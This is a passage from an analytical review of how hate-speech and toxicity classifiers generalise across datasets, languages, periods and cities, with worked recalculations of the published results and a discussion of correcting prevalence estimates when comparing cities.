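Razo and Kübler found that sampling by topic made abuse harder to detect in both collections, as Wiegand and colleagues would predict, but difficulty varied more between the collections than between the sampling methods. They conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. Since the two collections also recorded toxicity differently, "source" includes the labels as well as the platform. The study measured how difficult each sample was but didn't test transfer between them.

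HateBERT also failed across platforms. It is a version of BERT further pretrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse or hate. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) ran a ready-made HateBERT classifier on 100,000 English tweets, treating hateful and offensive tweets as one class. Its weighted F1, which averages the classes according to their size, was 0.485. A program that called every tweet normal would have scored 0.52. After further training on some of the same tweets, HateBERT reached 0.865, about the same as ordinary BERT. The model could evidently learn the task, but its earlier training was of no use on these tweets without new labels.

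### Tests on later periods

All three kinds of shift can happen over time. New slang and events change what people post, an attack or an election can make hate more common for a few weeks, and a word that once passed as a joke can later count as a slur.

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio et al., 2020) studied Italian tweets about immigrants and found that a BERT model for Italian was highly sensitive to the time gap between its training and test tweets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados cite the study as evidence that such models are brittle across periods. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin et al., 2023) compared datasets from different periods in several languages and found that models trained on older data did significantly worse on newer data.

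The COVID-19 pandemic is an example of a new event. One dataset in Antypas and Camacho-Collados's comparison consists of tweets about East Asian people during the pandemic. For each model, the researchers picked the version that did best overall after training on a single other dataset. These versions scored between 5 and 20 in macro-F1 on the pandemic tweets. After the researchers standardised the labels, 97% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 49. Given their much lower scores, the classifiers must have missed most of the hateful tweets.

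The pandemic dataset differs in topic and target as well as date, so this result can't be attributed to time alone. The unusual test set also makes success hard to recognise. A BERT model trained on all the datasets together, including the pandemic one, scored 49.3 on this test set, the same as flagging every tweet would score.

Old datasets change over time, which makes comparisons across periods harder to trust. Researchers often publish only tweet IDs, so others have to download the text from Twitter. By late 2018, Arango and colleagues could retrieve only 14,949 of the roughly 16,000 tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, partly because Twitter had suspended some users. Antypas and Camacho-Collados were missing about 10,000 tweets across three datasets. If hateful tweets disappear more often than others, a later copy of a dataset contains a smaller share of them than the original.

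### When collection and labelling are uniform

Most of these tests change several things at once, but Toraman and colleagues came closer to changing only one. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish from 2020 and early 2021. Each language had 20,000 tweets on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports). The search terms were mostly neutral words such as "church", "refugee" or "referee". Five students from the same pool of 20 labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal under the same guidelines. Few users had more than one or two tweets in the dataset.

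They then fine-tuned BERT on one topic, tested it on another, and measured

recovery = score of the model trained on the source topic / score of the model trained on the target topic

with both models tested on the target topic. Average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. In English, hate about gender was the hardest to detect with a model trained on another topic (91%). In Turkish, hate about politics was slightly harder (90%, compared with 91% for gender). Models trained on sports tweets lost the most when they moved, with scores 11% lower in English and 15% lower in Turkish than on sports, perhaps because sports fans have their own slang.

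These percentages flatter the models. Two thirds of the English tweets are normal, so a program that called every tweet normal would also "recover" about 64%. A fairer measure is how much of a model's advantage over such a program survives:

advantage kept = (score after transfer − baseline) / (score of a model trained on the target − baseline)

The baseline is the weighted F1 of always guessing the most common label. The figures below follow from the published scores and class counts.

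| Transfer | Trained on the target | After transfer | Baseline | Advantage kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between topics, English (Toraman and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 89% |
| Between topics, Turkish (Toraman and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 88% |
| HateXplain to the English tweets of Toraman and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 84% |
| HateXplain to Davidson (Alve and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 20% |

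The cross-topic result holds up well on this stricter measure. The Turkish figure is more convincing than the English one because 28% of the Turkish tweets are hateful, compared with only 7% of the English tweets. When so few tweets are hateful, a model could lose much of its ability to find hate with little effect on the weighted score.

A change of topic, which is a covariate shift, therefore doesn't by itself explain the large losses elsewhere. The same change did much more damage in datasets that researchers had built separately. Bourgeade and colleagues trained RoBERTa on two collections about racism and immigrants and tested it on misogynous tweets. It scored 35.9, roughly what a program that flagged nothing would get, while the model trained on the misogyny dataset scored 69.6. In the uniform English data, a model trained on tweets about race recovered 93% of the score on tweets about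 gender. The most likely causes of the large losses are among the things that Toraman and colleagues held constant: the labelling rule, the annotators, the search method, the spread of authors, the platform and the period. Their experiment can't show which of these matters most.

In the third row of the table, a BERT model trained on HateXplain, which had other annotators and includes posts from Gab as well as Twitter, did nearly as well on the English tweets of Toraman and colleagues as models trained on the uniform data. Uniform labelling therefore can't be strictly necessary for good transfer. Yet a model trained on the same dataset kept almost none of its advantage on the Davidson tweets. That model was weaker, but the test tweets also differ. Every Davidson tweet contains a term from a list of hateful words, and more than three quarters are offensive, so a classifier's performance depends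 almost entirely on where the annotators drew the line between offence and hate. On the Toraman tweets, a classifier can do well by separating abuse from ordinary conversation, which most datasets do in much the same way.

Prompted LLMs weren't trained for this task on any single hate-speech dataset, yet GPT-6 Sol did much worse on HateXplain than on HateCheck. A model's score can therefore vary greatly between datasets even without false signals from a particular training set. HateXplain was the harder test, with three labels instead of two, but Sol also classified as hateful many posts that HateXplain labels offensive, as one would expect if their standards differed. Better training data can remove the football problem, but it can't resolve conflicting definitions of hate speech.

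### Transfer between 14 languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) studied when transfer works. They fine-tuned the open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14, for 196 combinations. About half the posts in most of the training and test sets were hateful, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 score of about 50. The table shows some of the results.

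| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score of the model trained on the target language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Turkish | Arabic | 58 | 91 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

Classifiers transferred between some languages with no loss of performance, but between others they did worse than chance. The researchers compared the transfer scores with three properties of each language pair, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match. Similarity in grammar and structure had the strongest correlation with transfer (0.46), followed by overlap between the years in which the posts were collected (0.35). The difference in the amount of hateful training data had a weak negative correlation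 (−0.19). Squaring the correlations suggests that language similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank and overlap in time for about an eighth.

The effects of the two properties can't be fully separated, because the researchers correlated each one with the scores separately. The English, French, German and Spanish datasets all came from one compilation by Tonneau and colleagues, and all covered 2016 to 2023. Good transfer among them could be due to the related languages, the shared period or how the compilers selected the data.

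Transfer can work between datasets that share neither a language family nor a time period. A model trained on Indonesian nearly matched one trained on Persian, partly because the Persian model had only about 1,000 hateful training posts, compared with 4,500 for Indonesian, and so was easy to match. Transfer is most useful when the target dataset has few labels, but small datasets are also poor sources. For instance, transfer from Indonesian to Malay worked well, and better than transfer from Malay to Indonesian.

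Bokaei and colleagues also read examples and found that explicit hate transferred best. A model trained on Persian, a distant relative of French, caught a French post that wished death on people of a "filthy race". A model trained on Spanish recognised crude Chinese insults to feminists but missed a post that demeaned women through a story about an eighth-century emperor and his consort's family. A model trained on Korean did much better on such posts. The researchers suggest that shared culture and ways of speaking explain some of the transfers that language similarity doesn't. They present this as a hypothesis because they read selected examples and didn't measure cultural similarity.

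The same groups of languages transferred well to one another when the team repeated the experiment with two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B, so the pattern probably comes from the data and not from one model. Training on all 14 languages together raised the Spanish score by 5 points but lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16 points each.

The scores are much higher than any of these models would probably reach on a live feed. Balancing the datasets removed most of the prevalence shift, so the researchers could study language separately from differences in the amount of hate.

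## How one classifier performs in different cities

Cities in one country usually share a language, platforms and platform rules, so a classifier should lose less accuracy when moved between them than when moved between languages or datasets. Dialect, spelling, topics and the share of posts that are offensive can still differ from city to city.

Lwowski and colleagues trained a model on 35,000 tweets to guess which of 15 American cities each tweet came from. When the model used the tweets' words, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 7% for always guessing the most common city. When it used only the four scores that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator gives each tweet, it was right 37% of the time. Four numbers seem too few to separate 15 cities that well, so repeated posts from the same accounts may have helped the model.

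### A test in 15 American cities

The same team built GeoOLID, a set of 14,090 tweets from those cities, to find out whether such differences affect classifiers. The 15 cities vary in region, size and racial make-up. The team started with about five million tweets from these cities, taken from a collection of tweets with Covid-19 hashtags dated February to May 2020. They searched these for swear words, slurs from Hatebase, the phrases used to build OLID, and words such as "china" and "wuhan", and added some random tweets.

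Three graduate students labelled each tweet as offensive or not under OLID's guidelines, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.47). The researchers then relabelled the disputed tweets, which raised agreement to 0.83, and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. They decided, for example, that "Wuhan virus" and "Kung flu" are offensive, although the students had often not marked such terms as offensive.

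The five models were a linear support vector machine (a word-count model), three older kinds of neural network, and BERT. All were trained on OLID, which predates the pandemic, and run on tweets from every city. The table gives averages over the five models, and F1 is for offensive tweets.

| City | Offensive tweets | F1 | Accuracy | False positive rate | Black residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
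| Detroit | 40.1% | 0.715 | 80.1% | 15.5% | 78% |
| Memphis | 39.5% | 0.704 | 79.1% | 16.2% | 62% |
| Philadelphia | 34.9% | 0.696 | 82.1% | 12.6% | 28% |
| New Orleans | 34.9% | 0.691 | 81.7% | 12.4% | 54% |
| San Antonio | 40.4% | 0.673 | 77.3% | 15.2% | 7% |
| Baltimore | 30.5% | 0.663 | 81.5% | 12.8% | 58% |
| El Paso | 44.6% | 0.661 | 74.2% | 15.6% | 4% |
| Miami | 22.9% | 0.660 | 85.1% | 9.3% | 13% |
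| Columbus | 32.8% | 0.652 | 78.4% | 15.3% | 29% |
| Los Angeles | 31.1% | 0.643 | 80.9% | 12.4% | 9% |
| Indianapolis | 33.8% | 0.635 | 79.7% | 11.3% | 28% |
| Chicago | 32.5% | 0.629 | 79.8% | 11.2% | 33% |
| Phoenix | 38.1% | 0.626 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8% |
| New York | 27.0% | 0.621 | 82.7% | 10.6% | 22% |
| Houston | 31.9% | 0.588 | 77.0% | 14.5% | 23% |

(The figure for Philadelphia is wrong. The paper gives it the same population as Indianapolis, but it is a much larger city and roughly 40% Black. Correcting this barely changes the results below.)

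A CNN, a neural network that detects short sequences of words, had the highest F1 in all 15 cities, averaging 0.694. BERT averaged 0.634. It had the lowest average false positive rate, 8.6%, but missed more of the offensive tweets.

The share of offensive tweets in the table doesn't show how much offensive language each city produces, because the researchers had searched for it.

### Dialect and false positives

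The models wrongly flagged 15.4% of harmless tweets in African American English and 9.2% of those in Standard American English. Across cities, however, the false positive rate was only weakly correlated with the share of residents who are Black (0.10). Phoenix, which is 8% Black, had the highest rate.

Both findings can be true, because dialect has only a small effect on a city's average. If *a* is the share of a city's harmless tweets that are in AAE, then

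city's false positive rate = *a* × 15.4% + (1 − *a*) × 9.2%

The rate is 11.1% when *a* is 30% and 12.0% when *a* is 45%. This 0.9-point difference is too small to detect in samples of about 600 harmless tweets, where chance alone moves the rate by up to 2.7 points either way. Phoenix's rate is 7.4 points higher than Miami's. Something other than dialect must account for part of that gap, because even a city where every tweet was in AAE would have a rate only 6.2 points higher than a city with no AAE.

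A city's share of Black residents is an imperfect guide to how much African American English (AAE) its tweets contain, since many African Americans rarely or never use it. The average AAE score of a city's tweets rose with its share of Black residents (a correlation of 0.57), but San Antonio's tweets had a slightly higher average score than Baltimore's. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.52 between a city's false positive rate and the AAE score of its tweets, much stronger than the correlation with the make-up of its population. Swearing may explain some of this correlation, since it raises both the AAE score and the chance that the classifier flags a tweet.

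The Hispanic share of the population doesn't predict the false positive rate either. Miami is 70% Hispanic and had the lowest rate, while El Paso is 81% Hispanic and had the third highest.

A classifier can therefore be biased against AAE in every city even if its average results in the cities with the most AAE speakers look similar to those elsewhere. To detect dialect bias, an auditor has to compare the classifier's results for different dialects within each city, because city averages can hide it.

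### What the models missed

Lwowski and colleagues read up to 100 missed offensive tweets per city and sorted them by type. In El Paso, Phoenix, San Antonio and Houston, which they describe as close to the Mexican border, a large proportion were racist. Many called migrants a "horde" bent on violence, which was common rhetoric at the time and needs no slur or swear word. In the full Covid-19 collection, words such as "border" and "migrants" were most common in tweets from states near Mexico. Classifiers miss hate without slurs everywhere, but this weakness does more damage in cities where people argue about the border.

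In New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis, many of the misses were swear words with unusual spellings, such as "phucking" and "mothafucka". In Phoenix, some offensive tweets contained Spanish swear words.

These counts show what kinds of tweets the models missed in each city, but not how many. Recall, estimated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates, was about 65% to 68% in New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis. That was higher than in most of the other cities, so the unusual spellings can't have lowered scores there much. In Houston, Phoenix and El Paso, recall was between 55% and 59%, which fits the explanation about migrants, but it was just as low in Chicago, Indianapolis and New York, which are far from the border.

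OLID's offensive label covers any profanity, so missing a misspelled swear word counts as much as missing a post that calls migrants a horde. A hate-speech classifier would be right not to flag most of the missed swearing, but missing the posts about migrants would be a serious failure.

### How much of the difference is real

The paper concludes that "current models do not generalize across locations", in the words of Lwowski and colleagues. One reason to doubt a ranking based on F1 is that F1 depends on how common offensive tweets are. With *p* as the offensive share, *R* as recall and *f* as the false positive rate,

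F1 = 2*pR* / (*pR* + *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 13% everywhere would have an F1 of 0.59 in a city with Miami's share of offensive tweets and 0.68 in one with El Paso's, although it works equally well in both. That gap is nearly three quarters of the gap between Houston and Detroit. One of the paper's random baselines, which flags tweets by coin toss, shows the same effect, scoring 0.302 in Miami and 0.453 in El Paso.

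The classifier has almost the same F1 in Miami and El Paso, but its accuracy is 11 points higher in Miami. High accuracy is much easier to reach in Miami because a program that never flagged anything would be right 77% of the time there, compared with 55% in El Paso. Miami ranks first in accuracy and El Paso last, but they rank next to each other in the middle on F1.

A fairer comparison uses each city's estimated recall and false positive rate but assumes that every city has the same share of offensive tweets, the average of 34%.

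| City | Estimated recall | F1 as published (rank) | F1 at the same offensive share (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami | 65% | 0.66 (8th) | 0.71 (1st) |
| Detroit | 69% | 0.72 (1st) | 0.69 (3rd) |
| New York | 58% | 0.62 (14th) | 0.65 (9th) |
| San Antonio | 62% | 0.67 (5th) | 0.65 (10th) |
| El Paso | 59% | 0.66 (7th) | 0.62 (13th) |
| Houston | 55% | 0.59 (15th) | 0.60 (15th) |

The ranking of cities changes a great deal, but the gap between the best and worst shrinks only from 0.13 to 0.11. Differences in how common offensive posts are therefore distort the ranking but explain little of the gap.

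Chance explains some of the variation between cities. Each city has only 900 to 1,000 tweets, about a third of them offensive. Even if the true F1 were the same everywhere, samples of this size would produce a gap of roughly 0.08 between the highest and lowest of 15 cities. The researchers calculate that two cities must differ in accuracy by about five points for a comparison to detect the difference reliably. They also found that the best settings for a model varied from city to city, but many of the settings they compared probably differed in performance by less than a city's sample could detect.

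The false positive rate is better evidence of a real difference because it doesn't by definition depend on the share of tweets that are offensive. Yet it was higher in the cities with more offensive tweets (a correlation of about 0.80). Perhaps harmless tweets in those cities contained more angry or crude language, or perhaps the annotators missed some offensive ones. Either way, the cities' tweets differed in more than how many were offensive.

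The five models performed unevenly across the 15 cities but did not generally do worse there than on OLID, the dataset they were trained on, so "do not generalize" is too strong a description. All five had a higher average F1 in the cities than on OLID, and the CNN fell below its OLID score of 0.657 only in Houston. The city tweets were collected by searching for swear words, which may have made them easier to classify than OLID's.

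These results also can't show whether a model trained in Detroit would fail in Phoenix, because every model was trained on OLID, which isn't a sample of any city. The tweets weren't labelled by residents of the city they came from, so the test applies one standard of offence everywhere. All the tweets date from the first months of the pandemic, when terms like "Wuhan virus" were new, so the hardest city to classify might be different in another year.

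### Training in one city and testing in another

Schulz, Guckelsberger and Janssen (2017), in *Semantic Abstraction for generalization of tweet classification*, trained classifiers on tweets from one city and tested them on tweets from others. The classifiers detected reports of crashes, fires and shootings, not hate speech. The researchers collected tweets within 15 kilometres of the centre of ten cities in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Australia, and kept between 1,100 and 3,000 labelled tweets per city. Any two cities shared only 14% to 24% of their distinct words.

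In one study, researchers trained five kinds of pre-BERT classifier on tweets from each of ten cities and tested them on the other nine. The median F1, weighted by class size, was 0.907 when training and test tweets came from the same city and 0.790 when they came from different cities. Replacing place names, dates and times with general tags and adding categories of named things from an online database raised the cross-city median to 0.817. These changes made no difference within a city, where the classifier had already learned the local names.

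Some of the rules the classifiers learned explain the loss. One model trained in Chicago used the word "woman" as a sign of an incident, which worked there because of what happened in the city while the researchers were collecting tweets. A model trained in Dublin used mentions of trucks and a link. These are false signals, like "football" in the Waseem and Hovy data.

The share of incident tweets, which was 7% in Dublin and 36% in Seattle, also distorts this comparison. The table shows the measure used earlier for transfer between topics, which is the fraction of a model's advantage over always guessing "no incident" that remains after transfer. The scores after transfer are averages over the nine other training cities, with the general tags and categories included.

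| Tested in | Trained in the same city | Trained elsewhere | Always "no incident" | Advantage kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Sydney | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Seattle | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 62% |
| London | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 37% |

By the stricter measure, classifiers from other cities kept about the same share of their advantage in Dublin and Sydney. They appear to do very well in Dublin and badly in Sydney because they lost less than 3 points in Dublin and almost 16 in Sydney.

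Hate-speech classifiers could transfer between cities better or worse than this. Insults mention street names less often than traffic reports do, which should help. But people in Dublin and Sydney may disagree about what is hateful, even though they agree on what a car crash is. Schulz and colleagues collected the tweets in three different periods, so some of the drop in performance between certain cities may be due to changes over time.

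### Words with a local meaning

Vocabulary differs more between countries than between cities in one country, and these larger differences show more clearly what a classifier can get wrong. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked for such errors in Perspective API and gave these examples from India, with toxicity scores from 0 to 1.

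| Sentence | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 |
| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 |
| The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi swear word, then "let it go!" | 0.10 |
| Its English equivalent, then "let it go!" | 0.97 |

The tool raised the score for a harmless name for people from Tamil Nadu and failed to recognise a local insult to journalists.

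To find such words without labelled posts, the researchers ran Perspective API on 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they listed words that were unusually common in its high-scoring tweets compared with both its other tweets and the other countries' high-scoring tweets. Each list had between 260 and 666 words.

A word on such a list might raise the score itself or merely appear near words that do. To tell which, the researchers substituted each noun and name for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and recorded how the score changed. They sorted the words into four groups by the pattern of change. The first group, which included common insults, raised every sentence to a high score. The second, which included "muslim" and "feminist", mainly raised sentences with middling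 scores. The third had a weaker effect, and the fourth had almost none, either because the words were harmless or because the tool didn't recognize them.

Twenty-five people in each country then helped rate 250 of that country's words. Indian raters considered the group with "muslim" no more offensive than the group that had almost no effect on the tool's scores, so the higher scores were probably errors. They found the third group, which included "presstitute", more offensive than the tool's weak response implied. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Nigerian raters considered the group with "feminist" and "africans" more offensive than the group with almost no effect, and slightly more offensive than the third. Outsiders who corrected the tool by their own judgement could therefore have introduced new errors.

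The team couldn't retrain Perspective API, so they trained DistilBERT on a public set of comments and tested three ways to reduce bias from 120 suspect words: deleting the training comments that contained them, hiding the words, and training further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with each word. None substantially reduced the bias, and the first two lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.63 respectively. The bias remained even when the labelled data contained none of the words, so it probably came from DistilBERT's original training on general text.

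These results are about toxicity, and they describe the tool as it was in 2021. The words were tested mostly in artificial sentences, so the results don't show how much accuracy differs on ordinary posts from each country. *HateDay* measured that difference using random tweets.

### An American dataset in New Zealand

Wong tried to use a classifier to determine whether hate speech had increased in New Zealand between June 2018 and May 2023. This period included the attacks on two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, the first Covid-19 lockdown, protests outside parliament and a tour by an anti-transgender activist. The first model, a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, detected no hate speech in New Zealand or the United States.

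The move from American training data to New Zealand therefore can't be the main cause. The model had probably never learned to recognise the rare hate class, so it would have failed anywhere. Its macro-F1 of 0.59 on the Davidson data was already a sign of this, because a model gets that score if it averages 0.885 on "offensive" and "neither" and zero on hate.

Wong then trained a second model, continuing its general language training on 50,000 tweets from New Zealand before fine-tuning it on the same American labels. Macro-F1 rose to 0.77, and the model classified between 486 and 588 tweets a year as hateful in monthly samples of 1,000 tweets from each of 100 places in the country. But the words most typical of these tweets included "bugger" (a mild everyday oath in New Zealand), "buggered", "digger" (a machine) and "staggering". None of these words is a slur, though each shares a run of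 letters with one.

The score had improved even though the model was making obvious mistakes, because the score came from the American dataset, where such words hardly occur. Wong had no labelled posts from New Zealand, so he couldn't measure the model's accuracy there. The errors were visible only in the words the model flagged.

The regional results are also hard to interpret. Cities such as Wellington and Christchurch were consistently below the national average for hate and offensive language combined, and more rural regions were above it. Wong doubted that this pattern was valid. Tweets labelled offensive outnumbered those labelled hateful by more than fifty to one, so the pattern almost entirely reflects what the model classified as offensive, which was mainly swearing.

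The first model's results suggested that offensive language had become less common over the five years in both countries. The Disinformation Project, a New Zealand research group, had reported growing hatred of LGBTQ+ people on several platforms. Both findings can be true, since swearing on Twitter can become less common while hatred of one group grows.

### Tests with language models

No later study appears to have measured how accurately an LLM, or any other classifier of hate or offence, labels posts from several cities. An LLM's training data contains far more local slang than OLID does and may well include words like "presstitute". Its accuracy could still differ between Detroit and Phoenix, where much of the difference came from topics and from posts without any conspicuous word.

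In *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection Using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, Hossain, Roy and Das (2025) tested three small, older models on 1,000 comments from five parts of the world, translated into English. They asked the models to label each comment and guess its region, but didn't report accuracy by region. The published precision and recall also imply that two of the models got all 500 harmless comments wrong, which points to a fault in the scoring.

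The closest thing to a current city-level test comes from Singapore, where many people write in Singlish, a form of English mixed with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) compared three general moderation tools, including an LLM called LlamaGuard, with a classifier trained on comments from Singaporean forums. They scored each one by average precision.

| Tool | Any unsafe comment | Hateful comments |
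| --- | --- | --- |
| LionGuard (local) | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Perspective API | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The general tools did better on comments with familiar English insults than on comments with local ones. "Ceca", for example, is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and Singaporeans use it as a slur for Indians.

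The comparison favours LionGuard, the local classifier, because three LLMs labelled both its training comments and the test comments. LionGuard could learn the LLMs' standard, while the other tools used their own definitions. When the three human annotators all agreed and the LLMs did too, the two groups gave the same label 94% of the time, but the three people agreed with each other on only 53% of comments. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *LionGuard 2* that a newer version also beat several commercial and open systems on 17 benchmarks. Neither study tested the general tools on comparable forum comments from another English-speaking city, so part of those tools' poor performance may be unrelated to Singapore.

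## Comparing the amount of hate between cities

When one classifier is run on posts from two cities, the city with the larger share of flagged posts may not be the one with more hate speech. Flagged posts include false positives, and false positive rates differ between cities. In GeoOLID, they ranged from 9.3% to 16.7% for offensive language.

### What a flagged share measures

Like a dialect's flagging rate, a city's flagged share combines the hateful posts that the classifier catches with the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

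flagged share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose 0.7% of posts are hateful in both City A and City B, and a classifier's recall is 0.70 in both. Its false positive rate is 0.5% in City A and 1.0% in City B, perhaps because people in City B swear more. Out of 100,000 posts from each city, the classifier correctly flags 490 hateful posts. It also flags 497 harmless posts in City A and 993 in City B, so the flagged shares are 0.99% and 1.48%. City B appears to have 50% more hate, although both cities have the same amount.

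Flagged shares can even rank the cities in the wrong order. If City A's true prevalence were 1%, it would have 43% more hate than City B, but its flagged share would be 1.2%, still below City B's.

Equal false positive rates don't make the comparison accurate either. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 0.70 in both cities, and hate makes up 1.4% of posts in one and 0.7% in the other. It would flag 1.97% and 1.48% of posts, so the city with twice as much hate would appear to have only a third more. When hate is rare, recall affects the flagged share much less than the false positive rate does. Lowering recall to 0.60 in the city with less hate would remove 70 flags per 100,000 posts.

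### Correcting the count

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

It returns 0.7% for both cities when a researcher uses each city's own error rates. But measuring those rates requires labelled posts from each city. The table shows what it returns with other error rates.

| Method | City A | City B |
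| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the flags | 0.99% | 1.48% |
| Correct each city with its own error rates | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Use City A's recall and false positive rate for both | 0.70% | 1.41% |
| Use the average false positive rate (0.75%) for both | 0.34% | 1.06% |
| Assume that flagged posts are as often hateful in City B as in City A, and unflagged posts too | 0.70% | 0.95% |

Correcting with borrowed error rates is worse than not correcting, because it widens the false gap from 50% to 100%, or to 200% with the average rate. The assumption in the last row shrinks the gap but doesn't remove it.

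Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that this choice of assumption can change which platform ranks as more toxic. They used Perspective API to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. Crowd workers had labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and the researchers assumed that one property of those comments stayed the same in 2022. Towards the end of the year, their estimates put Twitter below Reddit in toxicity if they assumed that toxic and harmless comments each kept the same distribution of scores, but above it if they assumed that a comment with a given score was as likely to be toxic as before. Changing the assumption moved the estimates far more than sampling error did.

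A more accurate classifier reduces the error caused by a wrong assumption. In Wu and Resnick's simulations, the wrong assumption led to an estimate of 98% with a weak classifier when the true prevalence was 33%, but caused an error of at most about seven percentage points with a strong one. They warn that it is "never safe" to estimate prevalence with a classifier trained on other data without labelling some posts.

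Even with labels from the right city, the correction is unstable when hate is rare. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 harmless posts from City A and finds that the classifier flags five of them. The actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected prevalence is 1.2% at the lower rate and negative at the higher one. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a meaningless negative result whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate.

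Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who built such a measurement system for Pinterest, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

Var(*p*) ≈ [Var(flagged share) + *p*² × Var(*r*) + (1 − *p*)² × Var(*f*)] / (*r* − *f*)²

When *p* is small, the term with *f* dominates, so most of the labelled posts have to be harmless ones. To estimate City A's prevalence to within 0.1 percentage points, the researcher would need about 40,000 labelled harmless posts, even if recall were known exactly. Labelling about 27,000 random posts and counting the hateful ones would be just as precise, without a classifier.

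*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of rare events in police crash reports, avoids the problem by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier step had selected, 78% of which were genuine cases. A hate-speech study could do the same with high-scoring posts but would still need another way to estimate how much hate the remaining posts contain.

### Tweets and hate crimes in 100 American cities

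Relia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Race, Ethnicity and National Origin-Based Discrimination in Social Media and Hate Crimes*, compared 100 American cities using 532 million tweets from 2011 to 2016. They trained a small neural network to find tweets about discrimination based on race, ethnicity or national origin. They then used a rule based on pronouns to separate hate speech ("targeted" tweets, which are themselves discriminatory) from "self-narration", in which people describe racism they have experienced or seen.

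Relia and colleagues took their training tweets from the 11 cities with the most hate crimes, which were spread over all four census regions. They found tweets by searching for Hatebase terms, and crowd workers judged 1,698 of the 1,988 they labelled (85%) to be about discrimination. Davidson and colleagues also searched with Hatebase terms, but annotators called only 5% of their tweets hate speech. The two percentages measure different things, because Relia and colleagues had removed terms with common harmless meanings and their label included accounts of racism.

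The researchers then added 14,012 tweets containing none of the keywords as examples of non-discrimination, and later 1,000 borderline tweets that they labelled themselves. The final classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because keywords alone almost separate the positive tweets from the negative ones. Before the researchers added the borderline tweets, the classifier scored 0.85. Flagging every tweet with a keyword would have found all 1,698 positive tweets and produced 290 false positives, for an F1 of 0.92. Keyword tweets were also far rarer on Twitter than in the training data. The researchers' search counts suggest that about one tweet in 2,700 contained a keyword, so a false positive rate of only 0.1% could produce more false flags than correct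 ones.

All the cross-validation tweets came from the 11 training cities. To justify using the classifier in the other 89, the researchers took the 20 words and phrases that best predicted discrimination and compared how often each occurred in the two groups of cities. The rank correlation was 0.87 for these terms and 0.84 for the whole keyword list. The researchers reported no test of the classifier's accuracy in the 89 cities.

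The correlation does establish something useful. The terms that were common in discriminatory tweets in the 11 cities were mostly the common ones elsewhere too, so the classifier wasn't relying on vocabulary that the other cities lacked. But it can't show that the classifier's error rates were similar, for several reasons:

- A term can be equally common in two cities and mean different things. If most people who use a slur in one city are hostile and most in the other are friendly, the ranking is identical but the false positive rates are not.
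- The 20 terms came from a classifier trained on the 11 cities, so an insult used only in the other 89 could not be among them.
- The comparison pools 89 cities, from large ones to small towns. An unusual city would barely affect the result.

Local meanings could affect comparisons between cities. Some of Washington's apparent racism, for example, may have been about football. The city's football team was then called the Redskins, and the phrase "insane redskin trash" stood out in Washington but in no other leading city. The researchers also give an example of a tweet classified as discrimination that calls the team's fans "white trash" after a game. Known bots also made up 31.6% of the Washington users who posted discrimination tweets, compared with none in 18 other cities, and the researchers did not exclude the bots.

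### The link with hate crimes

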